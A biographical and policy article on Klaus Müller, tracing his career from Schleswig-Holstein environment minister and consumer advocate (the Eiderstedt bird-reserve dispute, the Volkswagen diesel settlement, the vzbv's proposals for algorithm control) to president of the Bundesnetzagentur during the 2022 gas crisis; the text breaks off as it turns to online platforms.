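# Klaus Müller: from Green politician and consumer advocate to president of the Bundesnetzagentur

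## Economist, Green politician and consumer advocate, 1998–2022

Klaus Müller, born in Wuppertal in 1971, is a German economist and Green politician who has led the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's Federal Network Agency in Bonn, since 1 March 2022. The agency regulates electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways. Since 29 July 2026 it has also been the country's main supervisor under the AI Act, the EU regulation that sets duties for artificial intelligence according to the risk of its use. Müller is an outsider to both computer science and regulation. Before 2022 he sat in two parliaments, ran a state ministry and then worked in consumer protection for 16 years, by the count of the Berlin daily taz in *Bundesnetzagentur* (2026). That record and his years at the agency offer clues to how he will use his powers over AI companies.

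Most of the dates below come from two official CVs, the Bundesnetzagentur's *President and Vice Presidents* and vzbv's *Lebenslauf Klaus Müller* (2021).

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1998 | Employee of the Investitionsbank Schleswig-Holstein, Kiel |
| 1998–2000 | Member of the Bundestag, the federal parliament |
| 2000–2003 | Minister for the environment, nature and forestry, Schleswig-Holstein |
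| 2003–2005 | Minister for the environment, nature conservation and agriculture, Schleswig-Holstein |
| 2005–2006 | Member of the Schleswig-Holstein state parliament |
| 2006–2014 | Head of the North Rhine-Westphalia consumer centre, Düsseldorf |
| May 2014–2022 | Head of the vzbv, the national federation of consumer organisations, Berlin |
| 2021–2022 | President of BEUC, the European consumer organisation |
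| Since March 2022 | President of the Bundesnetzagentur, Bonn |

Müller studied economics at Kiel University, where he took his degree, and worked briefly at the Investitionsbank, the state's development bank. In autumn 1998 he was elected to the Bundestag in the election that brought the first federal coalition of Social Democrats (SPD) and Greens to power. The coalition's best-known economic project was the ecological tax of 1999, which made fuel and electricity more expensive. Müller was still arguing for the idea in March 2006, in slides for a talk in Prague. Müller (2006) traced it to the economist Arthur Pigou, who wanted the state to tax "external effects", meaning costs that a polluter causes and other people bear. He did not think the tax would be enough on its own, and presented it alongside subsidies for renewable power and emissions trading. He also wanted a wider ecological reform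 of public finance.

Economists like to protect nature this way, by putting a price on the damage and letting people adjust. But Müller's hardest fight as a minister was over a law that forbade him to consider costs at all when he drew the map.

### Bird protection on Eiderstedt

Müller became environment minister of Schleswig-Holstein, Germany's northernmost state, in 2000. He also took on agriculture in 2003, just as his two responsibilities came into conflict on Eiderstedt, a marshy peninsula on the Wadden Sea where farmers have long grazed cattle.

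The EU Birds Directive of 1979 obliges member states to protect the areas that best suit certain listed species. *Ausweisung von Vogelschutzgebieten auf Eiderstedt*, a state government report to the Schleswig-Holstein parliament, describes how officials chose these areas. For most of the 48 listed species considered, they picked the five best areas in the state, then added wetlands of international importance. The European Court of Justice had ruled that only ornithological criteria count when choosing areas. Jobs and farm incomes can be considered later, when someone wants to build in a protected area, but only as an exception.

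Eiderstedt was on the list of five for two species, the black tern and the golden plover. Some 60 percent of the state's black terns bred there, but that was only 66 pairs, down from almost 90 in the early 1980s. Observers counted 20,192 golden plovers there in October 2003, about a fifth of the state's total. The European Commission had already written to the German government in April 2003 to ask for new sites or new boundaries at 19 places in Schleswig-Holstein.

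Farmers had good reason to worry, because the government conceded in the same report that making silage was incompatible with protecting meadow birds. The usual first cut in mid-May destroys every nest on the ground. The government offered a premium to farmers who kept their grassland, and contracts for further measures. But it could not yet say how much compensation would cost, and it had no written assurance that the Commission would accept contracts as sufficient protection. The Christian Democrats (CDU), then in opposition, had filed a motion in November 2003 asking for a pause so that residents could have the bird data checked within a year (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, *Ausweisung von Vogelschutzgebieten auf Eiderstedt*, 2003).

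By the spring of 2004 the quarrel had become ugly. The Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Plenarprotokoll 15/114* (2004) records the debate of 30 April. Lars Harms, speaking for the SSW, the party of the Danish and Frisian minorities, reported that the local councils had voted almost unanimously against a blanket designation and had shared the cost of a counter-report by outside zoologists. Ulf von Hielmcrone, an SPD deputy, complained that adults had taught kindergarten and primary-school children a rhyme warning Müller to watch out or get a beating.

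Müller began his reply by attacking the opposition. He then conceded, for the third time in that chamber by his own count, that in 1999, before he took office, the state government had misjudged how much discretion the directive left it. Every other German state had made the same mistake, which he thought made it no better. He would not repeat it by choosing sites on grounds that European law ruled out, and he rejected the idea that a government should wait for a court to rule against it before acting. He did not want to have the same debate again in two or three years.

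According to the SSW's *Eiderstedt*, Müller offered to take 5,000 hectares out of the plan, but the party objected that the government would have had to leave out this land anyway, since it consisted of arable fields and space for a road and an offshore wind port. In its decision of 29 June 2004, the cabinet sought to protect 19,800 hectares. Harms, in the SSW's *Vogelschutz* (2004), accused the government of protecting the environment against the people instead of with them.

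The ministry had received more than 1,000 objections across the state, about 420 of them on Eiderstedt. One local case shows how little discretion it thought it had. The seaside resort of St. Peter-Ording wanted a new golf course, with some 60 permanent jobs and an investment of 25 to 30 million euros. The ministry told a CDU deputy that the town had offered mainly economic arguments, which the law did not let it consider (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, *Vogelschutzgebietsausweisung Eiderstedt*, 2004). It removed the existing course from the protected area, along with part of the land where the town was looking for a new one, but kept the rest of that land in. The town could still apply for a permit, but it would have to either show that golf would not seriously harm the birds or meet the strict conditions for an exception.

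Eighteen private individuals from Eiderstedt and a neighbouring river lowland went to court, and four Eiderstedt municipalities applied for interim relief. The state promised the judges not to submit either area before a hearing in late August, as the ministry reported in the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Weiteres Verfahren zur geplanten Meldung von Vogelschutzgebieten gemäß NATURA 2000* (2004). The administrative court then decided the suits on formal grounds without considering the birds, which Harms regretted in the SSW's *Ausweisung von Eiderstedt zurückstellen!* (2004). In March 2005 Müller accepted two proposals from Harms. The state would publish its decision in a form that residents could challenge before it sent anything to Berlin or Brussels, and if they won, two independent experts would reassess the site. Harms announced the deal in the SSW's *Vernünftige Lösung für Eidersted*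 (2005).

After the state election of February 2005, the CDU and the SPD formed a coalition and the Greens went into opposition. Müller left office and spent a year as an ordinary member of the state parliament. The new government inherited the problem and the CDU's promises. In May 2005 the SSW recalled that many people on Eiderstedt had taken up the slogan that not one square metre should become a bird reserve.

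In January 2006 the new minister proposed protecting 2,800 hectares, and the parliament debated the issue again. In his speech, the SSW's *Ausweisung von Vogelschutzgebieten auf Eiderstedt und in der Eider-Treene-Sorge-Region* (2006), Harms welcomed the cut but doubted that the European Commission would accept it, because the minister had based the boundary on the black tern alone. The conservation group NABU Schleswig-Holstein made the same complaint more sharply in its *Erste Stellungnahme zum Gebietsvorschlag für ein EU-Vogelschutzgebiet Eiderstedt*, saying the Commission had expressly asked for lapwings and godwits to be included too. When asked in February whether the Commission had changed its mind, the government answered no, according to the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Vogelschutzgebiet Eiderstedt* (2006).

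As the doubters had expected, the Commission demanded more land, and by May 2008 the government was planning a site of about 7,000 hectares. The state reported the site to the Commission that year and declared it protected on 29 May 2009, according to Land Schleswig-Holstein's management plan. Land Schleswig-Holstein's *Eiderstedt (EGV DE 1618-404)* lists its official size as 6,704 hectares.

That is about a third of what Müller's government had wanted and well over twice what its successor first offered. In the SSW's *Nachmeldeforderung der Europäischen Kommission für die Vogelschutzgebiete „Eiderstedt“ und „Eider-Treene-Sorge-Niederung“* (2008), Harms blamed both governments. He argued that the Commission had never expected more than about 10,000 hectares, the area on the list of important bird sites that it used as a yardstick. Harms was a party to the dispute, but the final figure fits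 his account better than it fits either government's. Müller had been right that the state could not avoid the duty, but that does not mean the duty required 19,800 hectares. When he left office, the courts were still deciding who was allowed to sue.

### From the ministry to the consumer centres

In 2006 Müller gave up his political offices and moved to Düsseldorf to run the consumer centre (*Verbraucherzentrale*) of North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state. Each of the 16 states has such a centre, a non-profit association that advises people on contracts, energy bills, debts and insurance. The centres can also send warnings to companies that break consumer law and take them to court. The vzbv, their national umbrella organisation, lobbies the federal government and parliament and brings its own lawsuits. The centres get most of their money from the states and the vzbv gets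 most of its money from the federal government, though they also criticise these governments.

*Klaus Müller*, a profile by the Green party's Heinrich Böll Foundation, lists what Müller considers part of consumer protection. The list includes independent information and education, good regulation, the enforcement of rights, and market monitoring that openly takes the consumer's side, which a regulator cannot do.

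The Düsseldorf centre's case against the energy company RWE is an example of its enforcement work during his years there. RWE had raised gas prices several times between 2003 and 2005 under a clause that did little more than refer to a statutory rule written for a different group of customers. The centre sued on behalf of 25 households for about 16,000 euros. The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in March 2013 that customers must be able to see from their contract why and how a price may change. In July 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice found RWE's clause invalid, and the households won. The sum was small, but the ruling mattered because other suppliers used similar clauses.

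A centre could win such a case only for the people whose claims it held. Everyone else with the same contract had to complain or sue for themselves, and most people do not sue over a few hundred euros. Consumer groups had been asking for a collective procedure for years when Müller moved to Berlin in May 2014 to head the vzbv. There he also campaigned for public control of algorithms and brought his biggest lawsuit, against Volkswagen.

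### The action against Volkswagen

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had cheated in American emissions tests with illegal software, which made its diesel engines run cleaner on the test bench than on the road. It had sold the same kind of diesel cars in Germany. Nearly all the American owners joined a settlement in 2016, but Volkswagen maintained that German law gave its German customers no basis for compensation, as Carrier Management (2020) reported. Müller drew attention to this contrast in a speech of 29 October 2018, which vzbv (2018) published. He said that Volkswagen had agreed to pay 14.7 billion dollars in its first American settlement. In Germany, he said, Lower Saxony had collected a billion euros from the group and Bavaria was to get 800 million from Audi, while the drivers had received nothing.

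Three days later the vzbv filed its first model declaratory action (*Musterfeststellungsklage*), under a law that came into force the same day. In this procedure a qualified association sues a company, and the court decides questions common to many people's claims. Consumers who sign up in a register at the Federal Office of Justice are not parties to the case and carry no risk of legal costs, and their claims do not expire while it runs. In its guide for consumers, vzbv (2019) said it wanted the court to find that Volkswagen had deliberately harmed its customers in a way that offends good morals, which is a ground for damages in German civil law. It then wanted the court to decide whether Volkswagen owed buyers the full price and whether the company could deduct an amount for their use of the car.

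In vzbv's *Musterfeststellungsklage gegen VW kommt* (2018), Müller announced the suit with the motoring club ADAC, called the new procedure a milestone and said that consumer advocates had pushed for it for ten years. The procedure was a compromise, and vzbv (2018) acknowledged its weak points in answers to journalists. A judgment binds everyone on the register, even if the association loses. If it wins, the judgment settles only the common questions, and each owner may have to bring a second case to be paid. Drivers in 2018 therefore faced a long wait while their ageing cars lost value.

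More than 400,000 people registered, according to BEUC's *Settlement reached* (2020). The court urged both sides to negotiate, but the first round of talks collapsed in February 2020. Volkswagen complained that the vzbv's lawyers could not explain a fee of 50 million euros, BRF reported, and announced that it would pay customers without the vzbv. The vzbv replied in its *Musterfeststellungsklage gegen Volkswagen* (2020) that the deal had never been finished, that Volkswagen had agreed to about 15 percent of the purchase price, and that the 830 million euros the company quoted was a projection of the reserves it would need. The vzbv had also wanted safeguards on how Volkswagen handled the payments, so that people would not have to sue again if something went wrong.

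Ten days later, on 28 February, they settled after all. Volkswagen would make one-off payments of between 1,350 and 6,257 euros, depending on the model and its year (vzbv, 2020). BEUC put the number of people entitled at about 260,000 and the total at 830 million euros, or roughly 3,200 euros each. The total was the same as Volkswagen had named before, but the vzbv had gained control over the process. It appointed auditors to spot-check the payments, and a panel of three respected figures was to deal with disputes (vzbv, 2020). Volkswagen also paid up to 190 euros for a first consultation with a lawyer of the owner's choice, but only if the owner then accepted the offer (vzbv, 2020).

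Müller defended the settlement as protection against a company that had already cheated its customers once. He told reporters that customers no longer had to trust it "blindly", according to Gulf Times' *VW strikes dieselgate compensation deal with German consumers*. The Oman Observer's *VW strikes ‘dieselgate’ compensation deal with German consumers* reported that Hiltrud Werner of Volkswagen's board called the settlement fair and verifiable.

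The settlement is open to several criticisms. Well over 100,000 of the people who had registered got no offer. The rest received about 15 percent of what they had paid, and the court never answered the question that the vzbv had put to it. Owners also had to accept by 20 April 2020, although Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, was due to hear an individual owner's case in May. In that case, the court found that Volkswagen had deliberately harmed the buyer and owed him his money back, less a deduction for use, in return for the car. This was more or less the finding that the vzbv had asked for in 2018.

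Even so, the settlement suited some owners. A driver with high mileage could lose much of the refund to the deduction, whereas those who settled kept the money and the car. The vzbv pointed out at the time that the coming judgment had also put pressure on Volkswagen to settle. Registered owners who turned the offer down had until at least October to sue on their own, so they lost nothing by waiting for the May ruling. Roughly 70,000 people had pursued individual claims from the start, and those claims were still open when the vzbv settled.

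The vzbv kept using the procedure, including against Mercedes-Benz and the savings bank Sparkasse KölnBonn, according to Verbraucherzentrale Bremen's *All questions about the lawsuit against Mercedes-Benz Group AG*. In 2021, while still leading the vzbv, Müller became president of BEUC, the umbrella group through which national consumer organisations lobby the EU institutions. He also sat on the council of Consumers International, BEUC's worldwide counterpart, and on the administrative board of the product-testing foundation Stiftung Warentest. He left the vzbv and the BEUC presidency in 2022, when the federal government put him in charge of the Bundesnetzagentur.

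## The campaign for public control of algorithms, 2017–2021

In 2017, a year before it sued Volkswagen, the vzbv took up the issue of software that makes decisions about people. It published a paper of theses and invited interested groups to a debate on 7 December, which Müller opened. *Algorithmen transparent gestalten* (Müller, 2017) begins with two everyday cases. When Müller applies for a loan, an algorithm calculates how likely he is to default. When he shops through a voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa, software suggests products, and he cannot tell what data it uses or whether it discriminates against him.

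Müller explained that an algorithm, strictly speaking, is just a fixed set of instructions, so the road traffic code would qualify. He was concerned with algorithmic decision-making (ADM) as a whole: the input data, the goals people set, the criteria for sorting people into groups, and the result. The result can be advice, such as a credit score shown to a bank clerk, or the decision itself, as in the allocation of university places in France.

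Müller feared above all that software would repeat old prejudices on a much larger scale. He imagined a company that trains software on past personnel records to help it hire people who will stay and do well. If its managers have tended to promote men, the software may systematically reject women. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because companies treat such systems as trade secrets. He also saw benefits, such as personal advice for people who cannot afford a human adviser.

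Müller wanted companies to tell people when software makes decisions about them and on what grounds. He liked researchers' idea of a "digital package leaflet", modelled on the leaflets in medicine boxes. A rejected borrower might read that her income is below 35,000 euros and that she would have got the loan with 40,000. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applied from May 2018, required some of this, but Müller complained that its labelling duty covered only decisions that software makes alone. Credit scoring was not covered because a clerk makes the final decision, even though the clerk usually follows the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this gap in December 2023, when it ruled that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

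Since consumers cannot detect every violation themselves, Müller also called for an independent, state-mandated control system. Experts bound to secrecy would check whether a system obeys the law and suits its purpose, and whether it harms individuals or society. Rather than leaving this work to an authority alone, he suggested that companies could appoint algorithm officers and that an association like the TÜV, which inspects German cars, could carry out audits. He wanted advance approval in only a few fields, such as self-driving cars, and thought most software needed no checks at all. He contrasted the drinks machine on a station platform, whose workings few people need to know, with the calculation of an insurance premium.

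He could cite a representative online survey commissioned by the vzbv. Two thirds of respondents saw automated decisions by companies or the state as more of a risk, and over 75 percent wanted the state to be able to check whether such decisions are lawful. The results are good evidence of unease but do little to settle who should do the checking.

### The plan of May 2019

By May 2019 vzbv had developed the theses into a detailed plan, *Algorithmenkontrolle* (2019). The plan set out the federation's position and went well beyond Müller's speech.

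Lawmakers would first decide which ADM systems are relevant, meaning that they affect society and could harm individuals or society as a whole. The vzbv suggested several criteria:

- how far a system touches fundamental rights
- how much economic and political power its operator has
- how much consumers depend on it to get a product or service
- how many people it affects
- whether it might discriminate

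Lawmakers could then draw up lists of relevant and irrelevant uses. Such lists quickly go out of date, because an operator can alter a harmless system or put it to a new use. If there was good reason for suspicion, the operator would therefore have to reassess the risks, and the system could lose its exemption.

The vzbv wanted stricter controls for riskier systems. It wanted no special rules for computer opponents in games, and none for spam filters unless there was reason to think that a filter was losing important mail. It considered voice assistants a medium risk, because an assistant that steers its users to slightly more expensive sellers does a lot of damage in total, and people who have spent time training one do not switch easily. Operators would have to label their assistants, publish a risk assessment and let authorities test them, but would not normally need prior approval. Care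 robots, which might mix up medicines or injure a patient, would need strict approval.

Operators would do most of the daily work. They would document how they built a system, continuously check that it obeys the law, name a responsible person and maintain a technical interface through which an authority could run tests. Certifiers such as the TÜV could carry out audits and approvals under powers delegated by the state, though the vzbv warned that certificates lose their value when there are too many and their standards are opaque. The authorities could inspect any system completely, order the operator to change its data or criteria and, as a last resort, ban the system.

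The vzbv did not want one institution to supervise all this, because a supervisor has to know the field. The cartel office, the financial regulator BaFin and the data protection authorities would each keep supervising their own field. The vzbv admitted that this leaves gaps. No authority was directly responsible for voice assistants, and the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency had no power to inspect them. The vzbv asked lawmakers to look for such gaps and reorganise supervision where they found any. It mentioned the Bundesnetzagentur only once, in a list of authorities that enforce EU law.

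Much of the legal reasoning came from *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse* (2019), a study that the vzbv had commissioned from Mario Martini, a professor of administrative law in Speyer. Martini saw some appeal in a single authority, which could gather scarce technical experts in one place. He advised against it because the subject cuts across competition, data protection and anti-discrimination law, and no new body could master all of them quickly. The German constitution also leaves the enforcement of most federal laws to the states, and EU law guarantees the independence of the data protection authorities.

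He instead proposed a federal "national competence centre" that would lend technical expertise to the existing authorities, modelled partly on the Federal Office for Information Security. Lawmakers could also give it some powers to monitor products on the market. Most of the new duties for companies would have to come from the EU, because the GDPR leaves member states little room to add their own, and strict national rules might drive companies to laxer countries.

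Martini also thought that operators who took effective precautions should be regulated more lightly. The state would first rate a typical use, such as scoring, by its effect on fundamental rights. An operator could then lower the rating by taking precautions, such as anonymizing the data, if it proved that they worked.

The vzbv disagreed with its expert, Martini, about how widely strict liability should apply. It wanted operators of all relevant systems to pay for typical damage regardless of fault, as dog owners do, because a self-learning system can be as unpredictable as an animal. Martini would have limited strict liability to especially sensitive uses such as care robots, since software in general is not dangerous in the way a car is. His version seems easier to defend, because a wrong product recommendation is a very different kind of damage from a broken hip.

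### The Data Ethics Commission

In his 2017 speech, Müller had welcomed the idea of a commission that would propose rules for ADM within a year. The idea came from that autumn's failed coalition talks, in which his own party took part. The next federal government appointed such a body, the Datenethikkommission (Data Ethics Commission), on 18 July 2018. Müller was a member as head of the vzbv. The other 15 members included Martini; Ulrich Kelber, the federal data protection commissioner; Dieter Kempf, president of the Federation of German Industries; and Paul Nemitz, an adviser at the European Commission.

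The commission published its report on 23 October 2019. The report was a joint work, so its recommendations are not simply Müller's views. However, it describes what a risk assessment should contain, including measures of fairness and error rates for subgroups, in almost the same words as the vzbv's paper of May. The wording could have originated with either body, because the commission had been at work since 2018 with Müller and Martini among its members. The vzbv had wanted advisory boards at the authorities to represent consumers and civil society, and the commission added the companies concerned.

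The Datenethikkommission graded systems by their potential for harm, which combines the likelihood of damage with its severity. The examples in the table come from the vzbv's paper, not the commission, and their places on the scale are approximate.

| Level | Potential for harm | Proposed treatment | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or little | No special rules | Spam filter |
| 2 | Some | Labelling, published risk assessment, checks after launch | Voice assistant |
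| 3 | Regular or clear | Also approval before launch, where justified | Care robot |
| 4 | Considerable | Also a live interface for the authority and much wider publication duties | Credit score that many lenders use |
| 5 | Unacceptable | Full or partial ban | Credit score based only on a person's address, which German law already forbids |

The commission recommended putting the scheme into law through an EU regulation with general principles for all algorithmic systems. Further rules would spell out these principles for each sector. Existing authorities would supervise their own fields, and a national competence centre for algorithmic systems would give them technical and regulatory expertise, much as Martini had suggested.

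### A credit score under the scheme

The Datenethikkommission wanted safeguards for "algorithm-driven" decisions as well as automated ones. In an algorithm-driven decision, a human decides, but the software's result leaves little real choice. For example, a bank clerk might sign a loan refusal because the customer's score is too low. Under the common reading of the GDPR in 2019, the clerk's signature meant that this was not an automated decision.

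Under the commission's scheme, the level would depend on the harm one mistake could do, the number of people affected, and the market power of whoever uses the system. A score that many lenders rely on should therefore rank above one bank's private formula. From level 2, the operator would have to disclose that software was involved and publish a risk assessment. At level 3, an authority might have to approve the scoring system before anyone used it.

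On level 4, the operator might even have to publish the factors in the score, their weights and the decision model. The commission, whose members included the president of the industry federation, went further than the vzbv, which had wanted operators to show the weights only to the person concerned and the program code only to inspectors bound to secrecy.

An inspector could use the interface to submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and see whether the score changes. A supervisor such as BaFin might order the test, and the competence centre would supply people who understand the statistics. The vzbv also wanted scientific proof that a scoring method predicts what it is supposed to predict. The commission wanted the bank to be at least as liable when its software misjudged a customer as when a human employee made the mistake.

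### The vzbv's demands and industry's reply

The vzbv's *Handlungsempfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* turned the report into a list of tasks for the federal government. The government was to press for the EU regulation, give the authorities enough money and staff, and set up the competence centre. Germany did not create its competence centre for AI until 2026. The vzbv also wanted the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to cover decisions that people approve without checking. It asked for limits on profiling even where no decision follows, and for criminal penalties for anyone who re-identifies people in anonymised data. On the day the report appeared, the vzbv published a short English statement, *Recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission* (2019), with demands for the EU's legislators.

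Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, replied in April 2020 with its *Stellungnahme zum Gutachten und den Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission*. It praised the commission's report as an important contribution and agreed with many of the recommendations on data. But it objected that the commission treated algorithms as risky in themselves, whereas Bitkom thought the risk depended on where and how people used them. It complained that the commission saw a potential for harm even in the algorithm of a drinks machine. Bitkom argued that regulation on this basis would create useless bureaucracy and could undermine the government's own plan to promote AI.

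The drinks machine is a weak example because the commission wanted no special rules for systems with little potential for harm. Müller had also used the same machine in 2017 as an example of something nobody needs to inspect. Bitkom's broader complaint is stronger. New duties would begin at level 2, which covers systems with "some" potential for harm, and almost any software used to deal with customers can do some harm. A small company would have to work out its level before it knew whether it had any duties.

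On credit scoring, Bitkom wanted to wait to see how authorities and courts applied the GDPR, which was then less than two years old. Lawmakers could consider further rules if gaps or abuses appeared, and industry could deal with some problems through codes of conduct. Waiting would have spared companies some work but left borrowers with the risk in the meantime.

The two sides also had different ideas about trust. Bitkom thought the commission's focus on risk would damage it. The vzbv had argued in 2019 that people would trust ADM systems more if they could see how the systems work and if the law required valid data and methods. It wanted inspections mainly to enforce the law. But the two were not completely opposed, as Bitkom also called for better-staffed data protection authorities, partly to advise companies, and expected this to help with trust.

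In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which also grades systems by risk. The final law has four categories: banned practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties (such as chatbots), and everything else. The first and last roughly match levels 5 and 1 of the German scheme, but the middle categories differ from the German levels. The Act classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, but the provider normally assesses its own system, and no authority has to approve it first or monitor it through a live interface. The Act also covers only AI, while the German commission had meant algorithmic systems of every kind. Nemitz's post in Brussels and the vzbv's lobbying gave the German ideas a way into the European debate, but neither shows that the drafters of the Act used them.

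## President of the Bundesnetzagentur: gas crisis, online platforms and a second term

The agency Müller took over in 2022 supervises industries where competition does not work on its own. A town usually has one electricity grid and one set of gas pipes, so the owner could overcharge suppliers or shut out rivals. The Bundesnetzagentur decides what energy grid operators may charge and removes obstacles to suppliers' access, as Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2022), parliament's research service, explained. It also awards mobile frequencies to companies on condition that they cover enough of the country, and checks what train operators pay to use the tracks. It had weaker powers over the post, and Müller complained that he could not penalise anyone for late letters in a 2023 interview with the economists' association bdvb, published by Rugen as *In Zeiten von Angst, Instabilität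 und Krieg stoßen Märkte an ihre Grenzen*.

The agency belongs to the economics ministry's portfolio, and how independent it is of the minister depends on the task. It is most independent on energy grids. On 2 September 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Germany had broken EU law, partly because the government set by ordinance how the regulator had to calculate grid fees. The agency, then under Müller's predecessor Jochen Homann, acknowledged in a statement that it would have to change the way it worked (Bundesnetzagentur, 2021). Parliament changed the law at the end of 2023, and the agency now sets the method itself. In the gas crisis, by contrast, Müller's agency took over Russian-owned companies on the minister's orders.

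Politicians choose the president of the Bundesnetzagentur. The agency's Advisory Board, made up of 16 members of the Bundestag and 16 representatives of the state governments, proposes a candidate to the federal government (Beirat bei der Bundesnetzagentur, *Beirat schlägt Dr. Daniela Brönstrup als Vizepräsidentin der Bundesnetzagentur vor*, 2024). If the government rejects the proposal, it has to ask the Board for new names within four weeks, but it makes the final decision. In *Lichtblick II* (2025), an energy company's case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) found that such a board is compatible with an independent regulator because it accompanies the agency's work without taking away its independence on regulatory questions.

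The 2021 coalition deal gave the Greens the right to propose the next president, and Robert Habeck, the Green economics minister, picked Müller, a fellow Green, according to *German grid agency to get consumer advocate as new president* (Appunn, 2022), which summarised a report in the newspaper Handelsblatt on 20 January 2022. The cabinet then approved the Advisory Board's proposal on 23 February, the federal president confirmed it on 28 February, and Müller took office on 1 March. He had never worked for a regulator, but had run a ministry and two large organisations.

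In his first statement, which Bundesnetzagentur (2022) published that day, Müller promised to keep up the pace of approving major power lines, support the expansion of fibre and mobile networks, and strengthen competition so that consumers could benefit from low prices. Russia had invaded Ukraine five days earlier, but Müller said there was no immediate risk to electricity and gas supplies.

### The gas crisis

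In 2021 Germany bought more than half of its gas from Russia. On 4 April 2022 Habeck's ministry made the agency trustee of Gazprom Germania, the German subsidiary of Russia's state gas company. The company traded gas and controlled Germany's largest gas storage site, at Rehden, which was almost empty. As trustee, the agency exercised the owner's voting rights and could replace the managers. In September the ministry also put the agency in charge of two German subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft. The federal government took full ownership of Gazprom Germania, by then renamed SEFE, in November.

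Russia reduced deliveries through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline from mid-June and stopped them at the end of August. The agency now had to prepare for a gas emergency. If the government declared one, the agency would become the "federal load distributor", with power to decide who got gas. It would first buy gas at short notice to keep the network in balance. If that failed, it would order consumers to use less. The law protected households and hospitals, so most of the cuts would fall on industry.

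The Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 18. Sitzung* (2024) records Müller's account of the preparations to a Bundestag committee of inquiry on 18 December 2024. A crisis staff of 70 people, most of whom had never worked on gas, drafted the orders and consulted the companies that might receive them. By the autumn the agency had built a digital platform to collect data from industry. With this data, officials could have weighed the economic, social and environmental damage of each cut instead of reducing everyone's supply by the same percentage. The agency also modernised its crisis centre and set up a second one. It preferred to avoid rationing, and worked on market products through which companies could offer to use less gas.

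Müller's most visible contribution was publicity. The agency published regular reports on gas flows, storage and consumption, and he used them to urge households and firms to use a fifth less gas. In June 2022 he also suggested that the state could temporarily lower the minimum temperature that landlords had to provide in winter. The tenants' association and the housing minister, Klara Geywitz of the SPD, rejected the idea. The proposal was awkward for a former consumer advocate, because tenants would have had colder homes without any guarantee of a lower bill.

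The government never declared the emergency. Storage sites were full in mid-November 2022 and still about 64 percent full at the end of March 2023. According to the agency, Germany used 847 terawatt-hours of gas in 2022, 14 percent less than the average of the previous four years. Industry saved about 15 percent, and households and small businesses about 12 percent.

These figures fall short of Müller's 20 percent, although the year included months before he began his appeals. It is hard to say how much the appeals achieved, because the winter was mild and the extremely high price of gas would have reduced consumption anyway. When Müller himself explained to Rugen why storage was so full in spring 2023, he cited reliable deliveries from Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium, and said that some neighbouring countries had saved more than Germany, thanks partly to the weather.

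In the same interview, Müller said that, as an economist, he still considered markets the best way to allocate goods when conditions are predictable and transparent, but that they reach their limits in times of fear, instability and war. Gas prices had risen as high as 350 euros per megawatt-hour, and he attributed these peaks more to speculation than to anything rational. Even so, he was wary of the EU's price cap of 180 euros. He was glad it was high enough to be unlikely to take effect, since a lower cap might have sent gas ships elsewhere. He defended Germany's new liquefied natural gas (LNG) terminals as a kind of insurance, and expected the fixed ones to handle hydrogen later, after a costly conversion.

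He was just as reluctant to promise cheap electricity. Asked whether heat pumps needed a price below 40 cents per kilowatt-hour, he replied that politicians could not set the price as they liked. Instead, he offered heat pump owners lower grid fees under a law that lets grid operators control such devices.

### The argument over nuclear power

The committee of inquiry was mainly interested in another decision of 2022, whether to keep Germany's last three nuclear power stations running beyond their planned closure at the end of that year. The CDU/CSU suspected that Green ministers had ruled out an extension before anyone had examined it properly. Müller was an obvious witness because he was a Green and his agency had advised a Green minister.

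On 4 March 2022, Müller's fourth day in office, Habeck asked the agency for a quick assessment of what would happen if Russian coal or gas supplies fell, both with the nuclear exit going ahead and with it delayed. Müller told the committee he had asked his specialists for a strictly technical answer. They wrote that running the nuclear plants longer was "not absolutely necessary" for a secure supply, or "questionable", and he passed this on unchanged to two state secretaries, Patrick Graichen and Oliver Krischer. In April the agency calculated how many reserve power stations the grid would need in the coming winter. It assumed the nuclear exit would go ahead, because the law required it.

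In May an official from the agency spoke at a hearing in the Bavarian parliament. Bavaria's government was worried about its gas supply, and Müller had asked for a "very clear" commitment that the agency would look after Bavaria too. The press coverage surprised and displeased him. He told the committee that he had not seen the official's speaking notes beforehand and would have chosen different words.

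In July the agency considered whether longer operation would at least save gas. Its specialists thought it would mostly replace coal power abroad, because German gas plants were needed at times of peak demand. That answer is plausible, but the question was narrow. Even if German supply didn't require an extension, it could still cut emissions or lower electricity prices, and the opposition could reasonably want those benefits considered as well.

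Müller had publicly left open the option of running the nuclear plants longer. The grid operators had run a first stress test of the electricity supply in July. On 7 August, while a second, stricter test was under way, he told the newspaper Welt am Sonntag that nuclear power could not replace gas as an industrial raw material or as a source of heat. But he said the new test might show that the plants had to run longer, because France needed German electricity, coal deliveries were running into problems and many people were buying electric heaters. He later called the second test's results "sobering". On 17 October Chancellor Olaf Scholz decided that all three plants could run until mid-April 2023, and Müller welcomed this on Twitter as a wise compromise.

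His evidence makes it unlikely that he suppressed a warning from his own staff, but it cannot establish whether the ministries had wanted a particular answer. In February 2025 the committee asked the Bundestag only to take note of its final report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des 2. Untersuchungsausschusses der 20. Wahlperiode* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025).

### Online platforms and the dispute over REspect!

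In May 2024 a German law made the Bundesnetzagentur the country's Digital Services Coordinator, a role closer to Müller's old job as a consumer advocate. The coordinator supervises providers based in Germany and collects complaints from users under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that sets duties for online platforms and other intermediary services. Platforms must let users report illegal content, give reasons when they remove a post, and offer a way to complain.

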